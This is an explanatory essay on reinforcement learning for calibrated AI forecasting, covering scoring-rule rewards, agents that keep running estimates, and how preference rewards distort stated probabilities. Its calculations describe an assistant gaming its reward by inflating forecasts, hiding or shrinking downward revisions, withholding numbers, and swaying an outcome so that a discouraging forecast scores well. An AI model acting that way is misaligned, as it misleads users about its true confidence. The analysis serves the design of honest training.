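*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a betting website. For each question, the model read headlines from before a chosen date and gave one probability. The questions came in chronological order, and the model saw each one only once because a second pass let it memorize the outcomes.

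The standard training method made the model overconfident. It generates several replies to each question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model generates two forecasts, 10% and 0%. The 0% forecast scores better by 0.01 in the 90% of cases where the event doesn't happen, and worse by 0.19 in the other 10%, so the 10% forecast is better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every win the same size, so the 0% forecast gets the higher average reward because it wins nine times out of ten. Preference votes by raters who know the outcome have the same fault. With the division, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale. Without it, 8% were, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for that.

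On 1,265 later questions, the best setup combined seven forecasts per question and had an average Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, scored 0.202. The betting market did much better than all three, at 0.151.

In a 2026 comparison of five proper scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 7,000 questions about news events. They tested it on another 965, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". Forecasting 28.5% for every test question would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

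| Scoring rule used as reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Emphasis on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Emphasis near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Every scoring rule improved the forecasts, and the choice between the Brier and log scores made little difference to accuracy. Most of the figures come from a single training run, and when the researchers repeated the Brier and log runs, small differences in overall performance varied from run to run. The log-trained model's forecasts also contained less random variation, and this result was more stable across runs. That could matter in a conversation, where random changes in a forecast between replies look like revisions made for no reason.

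### Agents that keep a running estimate

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that revises its forecast as it works. The model searches the web and from time to time writes a note containing its current probabilities, its evidence and the questions that remain open. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the note.

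The researchers chose not to reward outcomes after finding, in 150 forecasting attempts by leading agents, that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right result about as often as attempts without them. Their reward comes from another AI model, which grades each stretch of work against 15 criteria without knowing the outcome. One criterion asks whether the direction and size of a change in probability are proportional to the new evidence. Keeping an estimate can earn full marks if there is no relevant new evidence, and an unsupported jump earns none. This criterion comes closest to what the bridge assistant needs, because it can reward a good revision that events later contradict. But going from no marks to full marks on it adds only about 0.07 to a reward that normally runs from 0 to 1.

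On 126 Polymarket questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.221. Note-keeping alone lowered it to 0.193, training on examples of good notes to 0.162, and the best version of the rubric training to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the market. On another set of 229 questions, training on the examples lowered the score only from 0.198 to 0.192, while the rubric training lowered it to 0.151. The rubric training's gains came from the rubric as a whole, so it's unclear how much the criterion on revisions contributed.

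The agent made a large downward revision when forecasting whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a given week. It put the probability at 98% after finding a reported high of $189.33. It then noticed that only prices after the market's creation counted, and saw a market price that favored "no". It lowered its estimate to 58%, then 47%, then 45%. The stock didn't reach $188 under the rules, so the revision cut the Brier penalty from 0.96 to 0.20. If the stock had reached $188, the same revision would have raised the penalty from almost zero to 0.30.

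Chai and colleagues chose that case to illustrate a successful correction, but revisions didn't always help. In a version trained with a different algorithm, the average Brier score on the 229 questions worsened from 0.176 at the first note to 0.183 at the last, while average confidence rose from 70% to 75%.

A second agent lowered its estimate sharply without finding anything new. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had existing models keep a running probability without extra training. Asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, the agent stayed at 65% through several inconclusive searches, then submitted 28%. It had combined two pieces of information it already had, which together suggested that the site's maps were fixed images that someone would have to redraw. The site didn't make the change in time.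 A rater who looked only for new evidence would have called this drop unjustified, but Chai and colleagues' rubric allows an agent to reassess old evidence. However, the other four attempts at the same question didn't draw this inference about the maps, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%.

Murphy also tried replacing the model's own revisions with calculated ones. A model rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, and Bayes' rule turned the ratings into a new probability. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier score of about 0.117, worse than the 0.088 for the model's own revisions. A revision that disagrees with a model's stated likelihoods may therefore still be the better forecast, which is a reason for caution about the BASIL check. However, the ratings were scores from 0 to 10, not probabilities, so they may have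 been poor likelihoods.

### From one answer to a conversation

None of these methods scores revisions in a conversation with a user. RLCR and the two studies of scored forecasts use one estimate per question. Chai and colleagues' agent revises repeatedly, but it works without a user who might object or hope for a particular answer.

Calibration training on single answers might still carry over to conversations, because a reply to new evidence is another forecast made with more information. But in single-answer training, the model never sees its own earlier estimate. Nothing in that training teaches it to disregard such an estimate, and preference training may have taught it the opposite. RLCR's calibration error also rose from 0.03 on the training task to 0.21 on other tests, although those tests still consisted of single questions.

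In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to replies that list several answers, each with its own confidence. In a test of medical diagnosis, a model trained to give three answers listed 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. A model trained to give one answer and then prompted for three listed 0.49, and an untrained model listed 0.41. Most of the benefit came from training on the format the model would use. The same may be true of revisions, though listing several diagnoses in one reply is quite different from changing an estimate between replies.

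A developer could plant a randomly chosen first estimate in training conversations that otherwise contain the same evidence, and score only the final estimate. The planted number carries no information, so a model that moves towards it would score worse on average. But if a planted 70% raises the final estimate from 40% to 51%, the expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.012, and detecting that reliably would take about 615 independent outcomes. Using fictional conversations where the right probability is known, and scoring the final estimate against it, would give a much clearer signal.

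### Adding a preference reward to an honest score

A developer who adds a Brier reward will usually keep the reward from human preferences, since users also care about clarity and helpfulness. If the preference reward depends on the probability the model states, stating its true confidence no longer maximizes the total reward. The following results are calculations, and the size of any real penalty is unknown.

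Take first a simple taste for high numbers, perhaps because users like good news. Let *p* be the true probability, *q* the stated one and *b* the bonus per unit of stated probability, so that going from 0% to 100% earns *b* points. Leaving out a constant, the expected reward is

$$-(q-p)^2+bq$$

Its slope is −2(*q* − *p*) + *b*, which is zero at

$$q=p+\frac{b}{2}$$

With a bonus of 0.2, the best report is 10 percentage points too high, capped at 100%. The assistant would say 80% and then 50% about the bridge, which is still a 30-point drop.

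A revision penalty works differently. Let *a* be the earlier estimate and *c* the penalty per unit of downward revision. For any *q* below *a*, the expected reward is

$$-(q-p)^2-c(a-q)$$

This is highest at *p* + *c*/2 if that is below *a*, and otherwise at *a*. With *c* at 0.2, the assistant doesn't report falls of less than 10 points, and it understates larger ones by 10 points.

| Earlier estimate | Right new estimate | Best report when *c* = 0.2 |
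|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 90% |
| 70% | 65% | 70% |

Raters may instead dislike any visible change, whatever its size. If each revision lowers the score by a fixed *k*, the assistant revises fully when (*a* − *p*)² is greater than *k* and otherwise doesn't revise. A fixed penalty of 0.04 prevents every revision of less than 20 percentage points and doesn't affect larger ones.

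If training covers the whole conversation, the penalty can also distort the first estimate. Suppose the reward counts the Brier penalties of both estimates equally and *c* is 0.2. Before the finance committee meets, there is a 35% chance that bad news will force the assistant to lower its estimate. A lower opening estimate reduces the expected revision penalty, so the assistant maximizes its expected reward by opening at 66.5% instead of 70%.

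Giving the Brier score more weight reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. If the weight is *w* and the penalty is *c* times the size of the revision, the new estimate ends up *c*/(2*w*) too high. Suppose a reward model takes off 0.2 points for the 30-point bridge revision from 70% to 40%, which makes *c* about 0.67. With a weight of 1, the assistant scores best by staying at 70%. With a weight of 10, it scores best by going down to about 43%.

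When the true probability is near 0% or 100%, the log score keeps the best report closer to it than the Brier score does. For example, when *c* is 0.2 and the true probability has fallen to 1%, the best report is 11% under the Brier score but about 1.2% under the log score. This is another reason to use the log score for rare dangers.

A penalty for moving away from the assistant's original behavior also weakens the score's effect on training. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out of their 2026 comparison because it would reduce forecast accuracy to keep the model similar to the original.

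### Choosing a remedy

The calculations support keeping the probability estimate out of the preference reward altogether. The developer scores the estimate against the outcome and removes every probability, including the earlier one, before raters or a reward model judge the explanation. The raters or reward model can then assess whether the reasons are true, relevant and clear, without a drop from 70% to 40% affecting their judgment.

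| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Score the number, and have raters judge only the explanation | Dislike of the number or of the change | Many conversations contain no forecast that anyone can score |
| Hide outcomes from raters | Outcome bias and hindsight bias | Dislike of the change itself |
| Correct the reward model | A penalty already learned from raters | The fix may cause a new bias or teach the assistant to give in |
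| Grade the revision against the evidence, without the outcome | Luck, and long waits for results | The grader's own biases |

Even with the numbers removed, an explanation that says approval is "now unlikely" reveals the direction of the change, and raters may still prefer confident prose. The explanation could also stop matching the number, for example by arguing that approval is likely while the assistant states 40%. To catch this, a model could estimate the probability from the explanation alone and flag replies where its estimate is far from the stated number.

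A developer can immediately hide outcomes from paid raters at little cost. But users may already know the result, and in the snowfall experiments changing a forecast reduced trust even before the outcome, so hiding outcomes probably isn't enough on its own.

Correcting the reward model is the only option in the table that also reaches ordinary conversations with little extra work, since the developer can apply it to every reply. But too large a correction would reward the assistant for lowering its estimates. Suppose the true penalty is 0.2 per unit and the developer adds back 0.3. The assistant then gains 0.1 per unit for lowering its estimate, so it maximizes its reward by reporting 5 points too low, going from 70% to 65% even when nothing has happened. A developer should therefore add back only the penalty that the paired probe measures, and only for revisions that follow new evidence.

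A reasonable order is to hide outcomes first, then score the forecast numbers wherever outcomes exist, and correct the reward model if the probe still finds a penalty. Grading revisions against evidence can cover forecasts that won't resolve for years. All these methods can be used together, as long as no second reward for the forecast number undoes the first.

### Where scored training goes wrong

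Easy questions can hide a failure to revise. In Damani and colleagues' tests on CommonsenseQA, every model was right about 90% of the time, so the model trained only on correctness looked well calibrated because it was always very confident. Conversations where the estimate rarely needs to change have the same effect. If only one training question in 20 calls for a 30-point revision, the average Brier score of an assistant that never revises worsens by only 0.0045. The developer should include many questions where the evidence ought to move the estimate, and should choose them without looking at the outcome.

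An assistant may also stop giving numbers. Turtel and colleagues, training on Polymarket questions, gave a missing or unreadable probability the worst possible Brier penalty, 1. Without a revision penalty, 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, would be enough, because an honest forecaster would gain nothing by leaving the number out. But with a revision penalty of 0.2 per unit, the bridge assistant's expected total penalty is 0.29 for its best revised estimate and 0.33 for holding at 70%, so it would do best by leaving the number out. A penalty of 1 prevents this, but the developer should apply it only when the user has asked for a probability, or the assistant will give numbers where nobody wants them.

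Outcomes often arrive too late to be useful for training. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) contrast these single, delayed results with numerical forecasting, where a model gets feedback at every step. They list one project that uses market prices as the reward instead, which introduces the market's errors into training. Chai and colleagues wrote many of their training questions to resolve within three to seven days, but skill at these may not transfer to questions such as a bridge vote months away. Old questions give immediate results, but the answer may already be in the model's training data or in a misdated news article. Turtel and colleagues used another AI model to look for such leaks in their 2025 test set and removed the affected questions.

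The forecast may also change the event. Suppose many of the bridge's supporters use the assistant, and an estimate of 10% would discourage them so much that the chance of approval fell to 10%. The expected Brier penalty would be 0.09, compared with 0.24 for an honest 40% that influenced nobody. The score would reward the assistant for discouraging them, and its forecasts would look perfectly calibrated. Xu and colleagues name this feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a problem for future work. Training on events that have already happened avoids this feedback, because nothing the assistant says can change the result.
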